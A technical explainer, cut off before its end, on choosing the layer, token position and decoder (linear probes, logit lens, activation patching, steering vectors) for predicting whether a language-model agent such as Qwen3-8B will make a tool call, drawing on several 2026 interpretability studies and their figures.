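# Choosing the layer and token position for reading a language model's decisions before tool calls and final responses

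## How an agent's turn unfolds and which activations can be read

On each turn, a language model working as an agent either writes a tool call, which is structured text asking outside software to act (search the web, run some code, send an email), or writes a final response to the user and stops. Researchers who study these models' internals want to know which is coming before the model writes it. They look in the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes for every token (a word or a piece of a word). Part of their motive is practical, since an agent's calls are real actions and the errors that follow from choosing the wrong tool can be hard to undo, as *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) points out.

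A common approach is to read the activation at the last token of the prompt, at a layer between the middle and the final third of the network. Whether that is the right place depends on what one wants to predict, how the model's chat format lays out a turn, and the method used to turn the activation into a statement.

### One request, two turns

A chat model receives one long sequence of tokens, which a small program called the chat template builds from the separate messages of a conversation. *Tool use*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that maintains the Transformers software library, gives an example in which a user asks for the temperature in Paris and the model has two weather functions available. Qwen's *Key Concepts* documents the template used by Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. In that template, the example runs as follows.

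1. The system text comes first. It holds the developer's instructions, then a description of each tool (its name, its arguments, what it does) and a pattern for writing a call.
2. The user's request follows, between markers that open and close the user's turn.
3. The template adds a few tokens that belong to nobody's message: a marker that opens a turn, the word "assistant" and a line break. This line break is the last prompt token.
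4. The model generates a tool-call marker, the name of the temperature function, the arguments "Paris, France" and "celsius", a closing marker and an end-of-turn marker.
5. The model cannot run the function itself. Outside software runs it, gets the value 22 and appends that to the conversation, where Qwen's template treats it as a special kind of user message. The template then opens the assistant's turn again with the same marker, word and line break. The new line break is the last prompt token of the second turn.
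6. The model generates one sentence, which gives the temperature in Paris as 22°C, and ends its turn. There is no call in it, so this is the final response.

The last prompt token is the same whether the turn will produce a tool call or an answer, and Qwen3 starts it from the same vector in both cases. Any difference in the activations at that position must therefore come from the tokens before it.

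Other templates end the prompt with a different token. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* notes that some formats have no tokens to open the assistant's turn. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, only marks where a user message starts and ends, so its last prompt token is the one that closes the user's message. In Qwen3, when a developer switches off step-by-step reasoning, the template inserts an empty reasoning block after the word "assistant", as Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) shows, and the last prompt token becomes the blank line after that block. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), Qwen was trained to respond directly after the empty block. The call or answer therefore begins at the next token when reasoning is off, but may be hundreds of tokens away when it is on, because the model normally writes out its thoughts first.

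Researchers who feed a finished conversation through the model in one piece may also read a different token from the one the agent had when it made a tool call, because the chat template can render the call differently once later messages follow it. In an example from Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities*, the template puts an empty reasoning block before a Qwen3 tool call but omits the block once the tool's result follows. Saving the exact token sequence of every turn avoids this problem.

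### From tokens to next-token scores

Inside the model, each token starts as a vector from a lookup table and then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, and each part adds its output to the vector that came in. The running total is the residual stream. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, set out the update, which for the token at position $t$ and layer $\ell$ amounts to

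$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_t^{(\ell-1)}$ is the state after the previous layer, $a_t^{(\ell)}$ is the attention output and $m_t^{(\ell)}$ is the feed-forward output. The feed-forward network takes $h_t^{(\ell-1)} + a_t^{(\ell)}$ as its input, so it can use the information attention has just added. Qwen3 also normalises the inputs to attention and the feed-forward network, rescaling each vector to a standard size (Qwen Team, *Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025).

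*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that attention at position $t$ draws on the states at all positions up to and including $t$, while the feed-forward network operates on position $t$ alone. Information therefore moves between tokens only through attention, and only forward. This forward-only flow is what "causal attention" means; "causal" here does not refer to cause and effect in the experimental sense.

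Later tokens cannot alter earlier activations. In Qwen's template, the tool descriptions come before the user's request, so the activations at those tokens are the same whatever the user asks. The software can also process the whole prompt once, in a pass called prefill, keep the intermediate results, and then compute only the newest token at each step. Prefill already produces the vector at the last prompt token, so reading it needs no additional pass through the model. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) presents this as an advantage of its method.

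To choose the next token, the model takes the state after the final layer $L$ at the last position $T$, normalises it and multiplies it by a matrix of output weights $W_U$. In the notation used here, the formula in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) becomes

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\!\left(h_T^{(L)}\right), \qquad p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The vector $z$ has one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary (151,669 for Qwen3). The second formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence, and runs the same computation at the next position.

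In Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, a tool call begins with the tool-call marker and a direct response begins with ordinary text. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the decision as whether the marker has the highest score in $z$ at the last prompt token.

Because layers only ever add, the final state is a sum:

$$h_T^{(L)} = h_T^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a_T^{(\ell)} + m_T^{(\ell)}\right)$$

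The hidden state halfway through the layers is a partial sum of the final vector that determines the next token, so it makes sense to read it. But the reading can mislead, because the remaining layers may add a large vector in the opposite direction.

### The grid of layers and tokens

The activations of one prompt form a grid, with tokens running from left to right, layers stacked from bottom to top, and a vector in every cell. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both have 36 layers, so a 2,000-token prompt gives 36 × 2,000 = 72,000 vectors, not counting the starting vectors below the first layer. Agents' prompts are often longer. Gong and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B on simulated customer-service conversations from a telecom benchmark, with contexts of 5,385 to 15,690 tokens, or roughly 194,000 to 565,000 vectors for a single decision.

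Researchers limit the number of activations they read in different ways. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) kept all the layers but only the last 20 tokens of the query, and trained a separate classifier for each layer and token position. On a 36-layer model, that is 720 classifiers for one property on one dataset. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) kept all the layers but only the last prompt token. For Qwen3-1.7B, this leaves 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers each, one from each of the 28 layers plus the starting vector.

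Because of causal attention, activations at token positions before the user's request cannot hold a decision that depends on the request. In an agent's prompt, where long tool descriptions come before the request, this may rule out most of the activations. Only the last position can draw on the entire prompt, though how much of the decision it holds is a question for experiments. The output weights turn the final-layer activation at that position into the next token. Final-layer activations at earlier positions cannot contribute to it, because there is no later layer to carry their information to the last position.

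The same layer number can refer to different states. Gong and colleagues number a state by the layer it is about to enter, whereas the formula above numbers it by the layer it has just left. In Kazei's saved data, the entry for layer 28 is the state after the final normalisation, but the experiments that alter the model's state act on the vector before that normalisation. In a 36-layer model, an error of one layer shifts the relative depth (layer number divided by number of layers) by less than three percentage points. Confusing a normalised vector with a raw one is worse, because the two can differ greatly in size.

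A researcher also cannot just try every combination of layer and token position and report the best score. Kazei notes that the maximum over 29 correlated layers is slightly too high even when there is no signal. Searching over tokens as well as layers makes a high score by chance more likely.

### Decoders, interventions and scores

An activation is a list of a few thousand numbers with no labels attached. A decoder is anything that turns it into a statement.

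The simplest method is the linear probe, a linear classifier that a researcher trains on labeled activations. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, adds a bias, and converts the result to a probability, $\sigma(w^\top h + b)$. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ but leaves the language model unchanged. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), for example, trains such probes to tell correct tool calls from incorrect ones. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the method in 2016 to examine what information a linear classifier can extract from each layer of a neural network.

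The logit lens needs no training. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) describes it as applying the model's own final normalisation and output weights to an earlier layer's activations. This gives the next-token scores the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. *What do your logits know?* (2026) attributes the idea to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who proposed it in 2020. Some newer decoders are trained language models that describe an activation in prose.

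Probes and lenses don't change the model's run, so they can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies the activation at one layer and token position from the first run into the second, lets the remaining layers run, and checks whether the output changes. Gong and colleagues do this with pairs of coding requests that differ in a single verb ("write" leads to a tool call, "discuss" to a text answer), and they count how often the copied activation produces a tool call.

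Steering also changes the run, by adding a vector to an activation. This vector is often the difference between two averages. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, it is the average activation over a few requests for the target tool minus the average for another tool. Adding it switched the call to the target tool in 56–78% of held-out tool pairs, depending on the model.

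Scoring a probe by plain accuracy goes wrong when one label is rare. In the arithmetic data of Cheng and colleagues, Qwen3-8B needed a calculator on 578 of 4,000 problems, so a probe that always answered "not needed" would be right 86% of the time. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a probe gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, which makes 0.5 chance and 1 perfect. The Matthews correlation coefficient combines true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN) into one number from −1 to 1, with 0 for a probe that does no better than chance:

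$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{n_1\, n_0\, m_1\, m_0}}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of cases that really are positive and negative, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers the probe labels positive and negative.

### What the reader has to choose

Reading an agent's next step requires choosing what to predict, which token and layer to read, and which decoder to use. These choices differ considerably across four of the works above.

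| Work | What it reads or controls | Token | Layer | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Whether the next token opens a call | Last prompt token | Layer 24 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, after a sweep | Patching and steering |
| Cheng and colleagues | Whether the model needs a tool, and whether it calls one | Each of the last 20 query tokens | Every layer separately | Linear probe |
| *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* | Whether the task needs a tool | Last prompt token | All layers together | Linear probe |
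| *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* | Whether the finished call is correct | Last token of the call | One layer at a time | Linear probe |

The choice of token also limits how the result can be used. At the last prompt token, the model hasn't started writing the call, so software can still influence it. For example, *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* uses the probe's output to choose a short opening sentence for the model's reply, which points towards either a call or a direct answer. At the last token of a finished call, the arguments are available to evaluate, but software can only let the call through or hold it back.

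The method used to read an activation can matter as much as its layer and token position. Ding and Zhang gave eight models yes/no questions in which the evidence in the prompt contradicted common sense. At the last prompt token, a linear probe recovered the answer supported by the evidence at least 96.9% of the time in every model. The logit lens, applied to intermediate states at the same token, recovered it only 50% to 58% of the time, so a researcher using only the lens would have concluded that the answer was not there.

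## Defining the decision that the reading should predict

A probe learns to predict whatever label a researcher assigns to the activations. Researchers can assign at least four different labels to the activation an agent computes just before it acts, and a probe trained on one label does not measure the others.

| Label | Question | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Does this model need a tool for this request? | Run the model without tools and check its answers |
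| Call | Will the model call a tool? | Run the model with tools and see whether it writes a call |
| Tool | Which tool will it call? | Read the name in the call |
| Error | Will the call be wrong? | Check the finished call against a correct one or against the tool's rules |

Whether the model needs a tool depends on what it can do without tools, regardless of how it behaves when it has them. The tool and error labels exist only for turns in which the model calls a tool.

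Whether a model needs a tool and whether it calls one are easy to confuse, but they can be almost unrelated. Cheng and colleagues recorded both for 4,000 arithmetic problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct needed a calculator on 2,085 of them and called it on 526 of those (25%). On the 1,915 problems it could solve alone, it called the calculator 600 times (31%). A probe that perfectly detected when the model needed the calculator would therefore predict its calls correctly only 46% of the time, whereas always predicting "no call" would be right 72% of the time.

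### When a model needs a tool

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* introduces When2Tool, a benchmark for the need label. It has 18 simulated environments, three of which require a chain of three dependent tool calls. The tasks cover three reasons for needing a tool:

- The calculation may be too large (20 + 20, or a product of numbers in the billions).
- The model may lack the knowledge (the capital of France, or a fact about an invented organisation).
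- The procedure may be too long to follow reliably (the output of a one-line program, or of one with dozens of iterations).

Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. The researchers had four Qwen3 models (1.7 to 32 billion parameters) and two Llama models (8 and 70 billion) answer without tools. On average, the six models solved 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. If a model failed a task, the researchers labeled the task "needed" for that model, so the same task can have different labels for different models.

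The researchers trained their all-layer probe on 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250, all from the 15 environments without chains. It reached an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the model. A probe on the middle layer alone scored 0.02 to 0.06 lower. Some of the overall score comes from the simpler problem of telling easy tasks from hard ones. On medium tasks alone, where the models succeed about half the time, the AUROC was 0.83 to 0.91.

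The researchers then used the probe's score to choose the opening sentence of the reply. If the score was below a threshold, the sentence stated that the model could solve the task directly. Otherwise, it stated that the model needed a tool. Averaged over the six models, this reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. An instruction to use tools sparingly removed about as many calls (0.46 per task, against 0.48 with the probe) but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points.

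Results varied widely around the average. Accuracy barely changed for Qwen3-1.7B and fell by about 4 points for Qwen3-32B. It fell by 9.8 points for the smaller Llama model and rose by 5.2 for the larger one, Llama-3.3-70B, which mostly ignored the opening sentence. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 should have removed most of that model's calls, but the total fell only from 2,976 to 2,804. When the researchers forced the opening characters of either a call or an answer, the same change in threshold reduced the total from 3,609 to 366. The probe predicted need well for this model (AUROC 0.94), but telling the model the result had little effect on whether it called.

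The same method can also increase the number of calls. Llama-3.3-70B normally made only 985 calls on 450 chained tasks, each with three steps. With the probe and the opening sentence, it made 1,789 calls, and its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 80.3%.

### Separate probes for need and for the call

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe for each label on the same activations. They labeled a tool "needed" if the model answered the question wrong at least once in ten runs without tools. For the call label, they gave the model a calculator or a search tool and used greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token. They tested two Qwen3 models and two Llama models on the arithmetic problems and on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions.

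Models' tool calls did not match their need for a tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. The more common type of error varied even within one model. Qwen3-8B made unnecessary calls on 38.2% of the arithmetic problems and missed necessary ones on 3.5%, but on TruthfulQA it missed necessary calls more often (17.9%) than it made unnecessary ones (13.2%).

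Probes predicted whether a model would call a tool more accurately than whether it needed one. Call probes reached a Matthews correlation of at least 0.4 over large parts of the grid of layers and tokens, on both datasets and in nearly every model. Need probes did so for most models on arithmetic, where a long expression is visibly harder than a short one. On TruthfulQA, where the wording of a question gives little hint of its difficulty, need probes reached 0.4 only in the Llama models, and only near the last tokens in middle to late layers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct showed a similar pattern. Across its 80 layers and the last five query tokens, call probes passed 0.4 at 90% of positions on TruthfulQA, and need probes did so at 40%.

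Each probe has a weight vector, $w_{\text{need}}$ or $w_{\text{call}}$, which points in the direction that raises its score. To compare them, the researchers computed the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(w_{\text{need}}, w_{\text{call}}) = \frac{w_{\text{need}}^\top w_{\text{call}}}{\lVert w_{\text{need}}\rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{call}}\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. In the Qwen models on arithmetic, the two directions were fairly similar in some middle layers, but the similarity fell to nearly zero in the late layers at the final token before generation. At the last layer for that token, the similarity in the 70B model was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

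Cheng and colleagues take this as an explanation of why the models fail to act on need, but a low cosine is weak evidence for that. The need and call labels are only loosely related, with a Matthews correlation of 0.22 for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, calculated from the published counts. Two accurate probes would therefore be expected to have different directions. The cosine also doesn't account for how the activations are distributed. If $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, the covariance between the two probes' raw scores is $w_{\text{need}}^\top \Sigma\, w_{\text{call}}$, which can be large even when the weight vectors are perpendicular.

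The researchers also sorted the mismatches by where they arise. They treated the need probe's output at the last layer and final token as the model's internal assessment, then separated cases where the probe was wrong from cases where it was right but the model acted against it. In Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the second group was much larger. Many cases in that group had probe scores close to 0 or 1, so uncertainty about need does not explain them.

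To measure this, the researchers ran a follow-up experiment on held-out questions. They forced a tool call whenever the probe predicted that one was needed and blocked it otherwise. Because the action then follows the probe, any remaining mismatch between the action and the actual need is the probe's error.

| Model and dataset | Original mismatch | Mismatch when following the probe | Mismatch if the model never called |
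|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | about 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | about 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | about 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | about 28% |

The last column is the share of questions on which the model needed a tool, calculated from the full datasets. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, removing the tool altogether would have produced most of the improvement. The probe contributes much more for Llama-3.1-8B.

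Steering gave causal evidence for the call direction. Moving the activations along it corrected at least 94.5% of the mismatched arithmetic cases and 66% to 99% of those on TruthfulQA, depending on the model and the type of error. The researchers did not steer along the need direction, arguing that no output directly reveals a model's internal assessment. But steering along it and counting the calls would test whether the call depends on need.

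Asking the model whether it needs a tool is a poor substitute for either label. When the researchers asked this first, the models' yes-or-no answers had a correlation of at most 0.23 with actual need. The question also changed what the models did next. Qwen3-8B reversed its decision about whether to call a tool on 49% of the arithmetic problems.

### A readable need and almost no calls

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ASA*, report a more extreme gap. They trained probes at layer 18 of three Qwen2.5 models to separate prompts that require a tool from prompts that don't, in coding, mathematics, search and translation. The AUROC was about 0.999 for all three models. But the 1.5-billion-parameter model called a tool on only 11.5% of the prompts that required one, and on 14.6% of those that didn't. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, never called a tool, so a probe couldn't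 be trained to predict its calls because every example has the same label.

The near-perfect score should be interpreted with some caution because this need label describes the prompt and not the model. Wang and colleagues built the two classes by filtering public collections of instructions and questions, without testing whether each model could handle them without a tool. A probe could therefore score well by recognising the wording typical of each class. Their control, which shuffles the labels and gives an AUROC of about 0.50, does not rule this out. Cheng and colleagues' lower scores on TruthfulQA suggest that need is harder to read when it depends on the model's own ability.

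The reading was still useful for control. ASA (Activation Steering Adapter) adds a vector at layer 18 when a probe predicts with high confidence that the prompt requires a tool, subtracts it when the probe predicts with high confidence that the prompt doesn't, and otherwise does nothing. In the 1.5B model, this raised the rate of tool calls from 11.5% to 35.4% on prompts that required a tool and lowered it from 14.6% to 5.2% on prompts that didn't. When the researchers added the vector on every prompt, regardless of the probe's prediction, the model called a tool on half of the prompts that didn't require one.

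The model made more calls under steering, but 74% of those 39 calls named a tool allowed for the task, compared with 96% before steering. The sample is small, but it shows why a result on the call label does not carry over to the tool label. The error label differs from both, since a call can name the right tool and still have invalid arguments.

### More than two options

A call probe puts everything that isn't a tool call into one class. But an agent that doesn't call a tool may be answering the question, asking the user for a missing detail or explaining that it can't help, and a developer may want to treat these differently. The agent's software may also be able to pass the request to a stronger model.

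*Multi-Head Latent Control* (Ghasemabadi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers these options with two small trained networks, or heads, attached to an unchanged model. The first head predicts whether the model's answer will be good enough. If this score is below 0.8, the system defers to a larger model. Otherwise, it keeps the smaller model, and the second head gives separate scores between 0 and 1 for asking for information, calling a tool and abstaining. The system takes the highest-scoring option if that score exceeds 0.5 and otherwise lets the model answer directly. For example, scores of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 would lead to a tool call, and scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 to a direct answer.

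Both heads read activations from the tokens the model generates, not from the prompt, so in the standard setup they run after the model has written a response. Their labels describe what should happen. For the first head, a judge model (another language model used for grading) scored each response against a reference answer. For the second head, the label is the option a judge chose as correct for each question in When2Call, a benchmark of decisions about when to use tools, regardless of what the model itself chose.

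The second head therefore improves on the model only where the two disagree. On When2Call, Qwen3-VL-2B chose the right option 52.7% of the time, and the head raised this to 65.1%. If the head were used to predict the model's own choice, each of its corrections would count as an error.

Ghasemabadi and colleagues also used the first head to trigger web searches on trivia questions. Without the head, Qwen3-VL-4B searched 67 times and failed to search on 708 questions where it needed to. When the head triggered searches, the system searched 518 times and failed to search on 244 such questions, and the score rose from 0.29 to 0.76.

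The best layer also depended on the label. A middle layer was more accurate than the final layer for choosing among the options (70.1% versus 66.0%). The researchers preferred the final layer for predicting whether the answer would be good enough, although the layers differed little.

### Labels from sampled runs

Even when the label is defined correctly, a single run may not be enough to determine its value. In normal use, software samples each token at random from the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to a tool call in one run and a final response in the next.

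Suppose that, from a given state, the model calls a tool with probability $p$. A decoder that receives only this state must make its prediction before the draw. If it predicts "call" with probability $r$, its chance of being right is

$$r\,p + (1-r)(1-p) \le \max(p,\,1-p)$$

The best strategy is to always predict the more likely outcome. No probe, lens or trained language model can do better, however much information it extracts from the state. The highest possible accuracy on a dataset is therefore the average of $\max(p, 1-p)$ over its prompts.

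If the model makes a call with probability $p = 0.7$, a decoder that always predicts a call is right 70% of the time. One that predicts a call at random in 70% of cases, matching the model's own frequencies, is right only $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$ of the time. AUROC is limited too. If half the prompts in a test set have $p = 0.7$ and the other half have $p = 0.3$, a decoder that knows every probability exactly scores an AUROC of only 0.70 against single runs. A researcher could easily mistake that score for a weak signal in the activations.

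Repeated sampling from the same prompt gives a better label. If the model calls a tool in $k$ of $n$ runs, the fraction $k/n$ estimates $p$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p = 0.7$:

| Runs | Standard error of the estimate | Chance that the majority outcome is "call" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 84% |
| 11 | 0.14 | 92% |
| 101 | 0.05 | over 99.9% |

When each label comes from a single run, three in ten are the opposite of what the model usually does at that prompt, compared with fewer than one in ten when each label is the majority outcome of 11 runs. With repeated runs, the researcher can test the decoder on the majority outcome, for which 100% accuracy is possible in principle, or compare its output with the estimated probability. Single-run labels do less harm in training than in testing because the noise averages out over many similar prompts.

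When any tool call must begin with the next token, as in Qwen3 with reasoning off, the softmax at the last prompt token gives $p$ directly, without sampling. If the model reasons first, $p$ depends on everything it might write before acting, and the practical way to estimate it is to run the model repeatedly.

Greedy decoding removes the randomness, but the resulting labels don't show how often the model would call a tool under sampling. Cheng and colleagues measure how close a model is to a call by dividing the probability of the tool-call marker by the sum of that probability and the probability of the best alternative token. Greedy decoding produces a call when this value is above 0.5. Suppose the marker has probability 0.4, the best alternative has 0.1 and many other tokens share the rest. The measure is then 0.8 and greedy decoding always calls, but sampling from these probabilities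 calls only 40% of the time. If an agent will run with sampling, its call labels should come from sampling with the same settings.

The need label also depends on the number of runs. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ chance of ten correct answers in a row, so a rule that assigns the label "needed" after any failure in ten runs would do so 40% of the time. With five runs the figure would be 23%, and with fifteen 54%. In the arithmetic data, increasing the runs from five to fifteen raised the average share of problems labeled "needed" from 26.2% to 34.7%. When2Tool does not require repeated success, so its need scores are not directly comparable with those of Cheng and colleagues.

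## The last prompt token before a tool call

Researchers who want to predict a tool call before the model writes it usually start with the activation at the last prompt token. This is the only prompt token whose activation can depend on the whole prompt, and its final-layer activation alone determines the scores for the first generated token. Kazei also points out that the model hasn't generated anything yet. At a generated token, the activation also reflects what the model has already written, which is now part of its input. Probing the last prompt token also takes little time, adding less than a millisecond per task to the normal pass over the prompt in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*.

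These reasons are strongest for the first generated token. Every later token can attend directly to the request and the tool descriptions, so the last prompt token doesn't have to contain a plan for the whole call. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* describes an experiment with 15 tools, four of which had names beginning with the token "get". An edit to the last-layer activation at the last prompt token was meant to turn a weather request into a call to get_news. The edit favoured "get", which the model was going to write anyway, and the model then completed the name as get_weather. Later tokens cannot attend to a last-layer edit, so the model computed the rest of the name from the unedited prompt. None of the eight main models switched from one "get" tool to another.

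In three models, increasing the tool list from 15 to 150 tools reduced the share of edited calls with the correct full name from 63–75% to 20–25%, although nearly all edited calls still began with the right token. An edit in a middle layer can affect later tokens through attention in the layers above it. The model may still get the arguments right even if a decoder can't detect them at the last prompt token.

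### Pairs of prompts that differ in one verb

Gong and colleagues tested what the last prompt token contributes to the decision to call a tool. Because many parts of an agent's prompt could affect this decision, including the role instructions, tool descriptions, format instructions and request, they looked for the smallest change that would reverse it. In coding tasks, they found that changing one verb was enough. Five "execution" verbs (add, build, complete, save, write) tend to produce a call, and five "analysis" verbs (discuss, explore, inspect, review, study) tend to produce text.

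One pair of prompts differs only in whether the user asks the model to "save" or "explore" the function body in a file called solve.py. Both prompts provide a single tool, which writes a file. Reasoning is off, so any tool call begins at the first token after the prompt.

For Qwen3-8B, the researchers collected 500 such pairs from four public sets of programming problems, using 300 to develop their method and holding out 200 for testing. They kept only pairs in which the execution verb led to a tool call and the analysis verb led to text. The results therefore show how a verb's effect reaches the output, but not how often verbs have this effect in ordinary requests.

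The effect also depends on the available tool. The model called the file-writing tool on 100% of "write" requests and 4% of "review" requests. When a tool for submitting a review replaced it, the model called the new tool on 34% of "write" requests and 100% of "review" requests.

### The signal moves from the verb to the last token

To locate the decision, Gong and colleagues copied activations from the execution run into the analysis run, one layer and one token position at a time. They compared the verb's position with the last prompt token. Copying the activation at the verb restored the call in earlier layers, but in later layers the effect moved to the last prompt token. At layer 24 of 36, copying the activation at that token produced a call on all 200 held-out analysis prompts.

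A score of 100% is more informative at layer 24 than at the last layer, where the copied activation fully determines the next token. Twelve layers remain after layer 24, and in them the last token can still attend to the analysis verb and the rest of the original prompt. Attending to them did not undo the copied state on any of the 200 prompts.

A probe on the same token could tell execution prompts from analysis prompts with an AUROC above 0.9 as early as layer 1. So information about the verb reaches the last token almost immediately, but the state that controls the call forms much later. A probe that scores well at this token in an early layer may only be detecting the wording of the request.

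### Averaging, adding and removing the vector

The researchers then reduced the difference between the two kinds of prompt to a single vector. For each of the 300 development pairs, they subtracted the analysis activation from the execution activation at the last prompt token, and they averaged the results:

$$\mu_\Delta = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\left[h_T^{(24)}(x_i^{\text{exec}}) - h_T^{(24)}(x_i^{\text{analysis}})\right]$$

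Here $h_T^{(24)}$ is the state entering layer 24. The intervention added $\mu_\Delta$ to this state on held-out analysis prompts and subtracted it on held-out execution prompts. The rest of the model then ran as usual.

| Intervention | Calls before | Calls after | Marker's score before | Marker's score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the vector to analysis prompts | 0% | 100% | 25.11 | 32.50 |
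| Subtract it from execution prompts | 100% | 0% | 32.28 | 24.80 |

Before any intervention, the tool-call marker's average score differed by 32.28 − 25.11 = 7.17 between the two kinds of prompt. Adding the vector raised the average score by 7.39, or 1.03 times that difference, and subtracting it lowered the score by 7.48, or 1.04 times. The average vector therefore had about the same effect on the marker's score as changing the verb.

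The researchers repeated the test at neighbouring layers, with a new vector for each layer and 300 other held-out pairs.

| Layer | Calls on analysis prompts after adding | Calls on execution prompts after subtracting |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 82.0% | 45.7% |
| 23 | 100.0% | 12.0% |
| 24 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| 25 | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Layer 24 is the earliest of the four layers at which the vector works completely in both directions. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect at layers 22, 23 and 25, but adding one at layer 24 produced a call on 18.7% of analysis prompts. The direction of the vector clearly matters, but at layer 24 some prompts are close enough to a call that even a random vector can cause one.

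### How the format instructions and the request set the vector

Gong and colleagues also asked why the two kinds of prompt differ at this token. They removed parts of the system text and measured the average probability that the next token was the tool-call marker, both for analysis verbs and for neutral ones such as "consider" and "handle".

| System text | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
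| Role instructions, tool description and format instructions | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Without the tool description | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Without the format instructions | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 |
| Format instructions only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The format instructions tell the model to write calls as JSON between two markers. Without the tool description, these instructions make a call nearly certain whatever verb the request uses. Adding the description makes the model sensitive to what the user asked for. The user's message must also contain a task, since the model made no calls after an empty message, a greeting or an unrelated question. Because the starting probability of a call depends so much on the format instructions, a probe threshold set under one system prompt may be wrong under another.

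To see where the vector forms, the researchers measured the average gap between execution and analysis prompts along its direction at every layer. The gap was close to zero for the first fifteen layers, then grew slowly, and rose sharply in layers 20 to 23. In those four layers, feed-forward networks contributed 77.7% of the increase and attention 22.3%.

They then used transcoders to split the feed-forward outputs into features. A transcoder is a network trained to approximate a feed-forward network's output as a sum of fixed directions, each scaled by how active its feature is. Features that were more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the gap as features more active on execution prompts, mostly by pushing against the call direction. One feature in layer 23 responds most to "discuss" and "explore", and its output direction is close to words such as "none", "neither"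 and "nothing". The researchers conclude that calling a tool is the default for a coding task under this system prompt, and that analysis verbs suppress it.

Two interventions support this account:

- Switching off the five strongest suppressing features, out of 655,360, raised calls on analysis prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%. Switching off random suppressing features from the same layers left the rate at 2.5%. The five features accounted for only about 9% of the gap, so most of the suppression comes from elsewhere.
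- Replacing all the feed-forward outputs of layers 20 to 23 at the last prompt token with those from the paired execution prompt raised calls on analysis prompts from 3% to 95%. When the researchers then restored only the original component along the vector's direction, calls fell to 0%. When they restored everything except that component, calls stayed at 99.5%.

The second result is strong evidence that this one direction carries the effect on analysis prompts. The reverse swap had a much smaller effect, reducing calls on execution prompts from 100% to 93%.

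Later layers turn the state into a marker. Three attention heads, one in layer 29 and two in layer 33, attend more to the format instructions on execution prompts than on analysis prompts. The head in layer 29 contributed 6.99 to the marker's score on execution prompts and 1.43 on analysis prompts. Adding the vector at layer 24 raised its contribution on analysis prompts to 6.91, with no change to the prompt's text. In layer 34, a feature that responds to the boundaries of tool descriptions also raises the marker's score. Setting only this feature to its value on execution prompts produced calls on 37.0% of analysis prompts. The rate was 6.5% for a control feature and 41.0% when the researchers replaced the layer's whole feed-forward output.

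### Weaker control in long conversations

The vector came from single coding requests, so Gong and colleagues also tested it on web search, database queries and email. They kept its direction and adjusted its length using separate examples from each domain. On 100 held-out pairs per domain, adding the vector always produced a tool call and subtracting it always prevented one.

Subtracting the vector also suppressed tool calls on requests without an explicit action verb, such as questions beginning "Is it true that". Of the 160 such requests that led Qwen3-8B to call a tool, it suppressed the call in 93.1%. At 1.5 times its length, the vector suppressed the call in all 160, while a random vector of that length did so in 16.2%.

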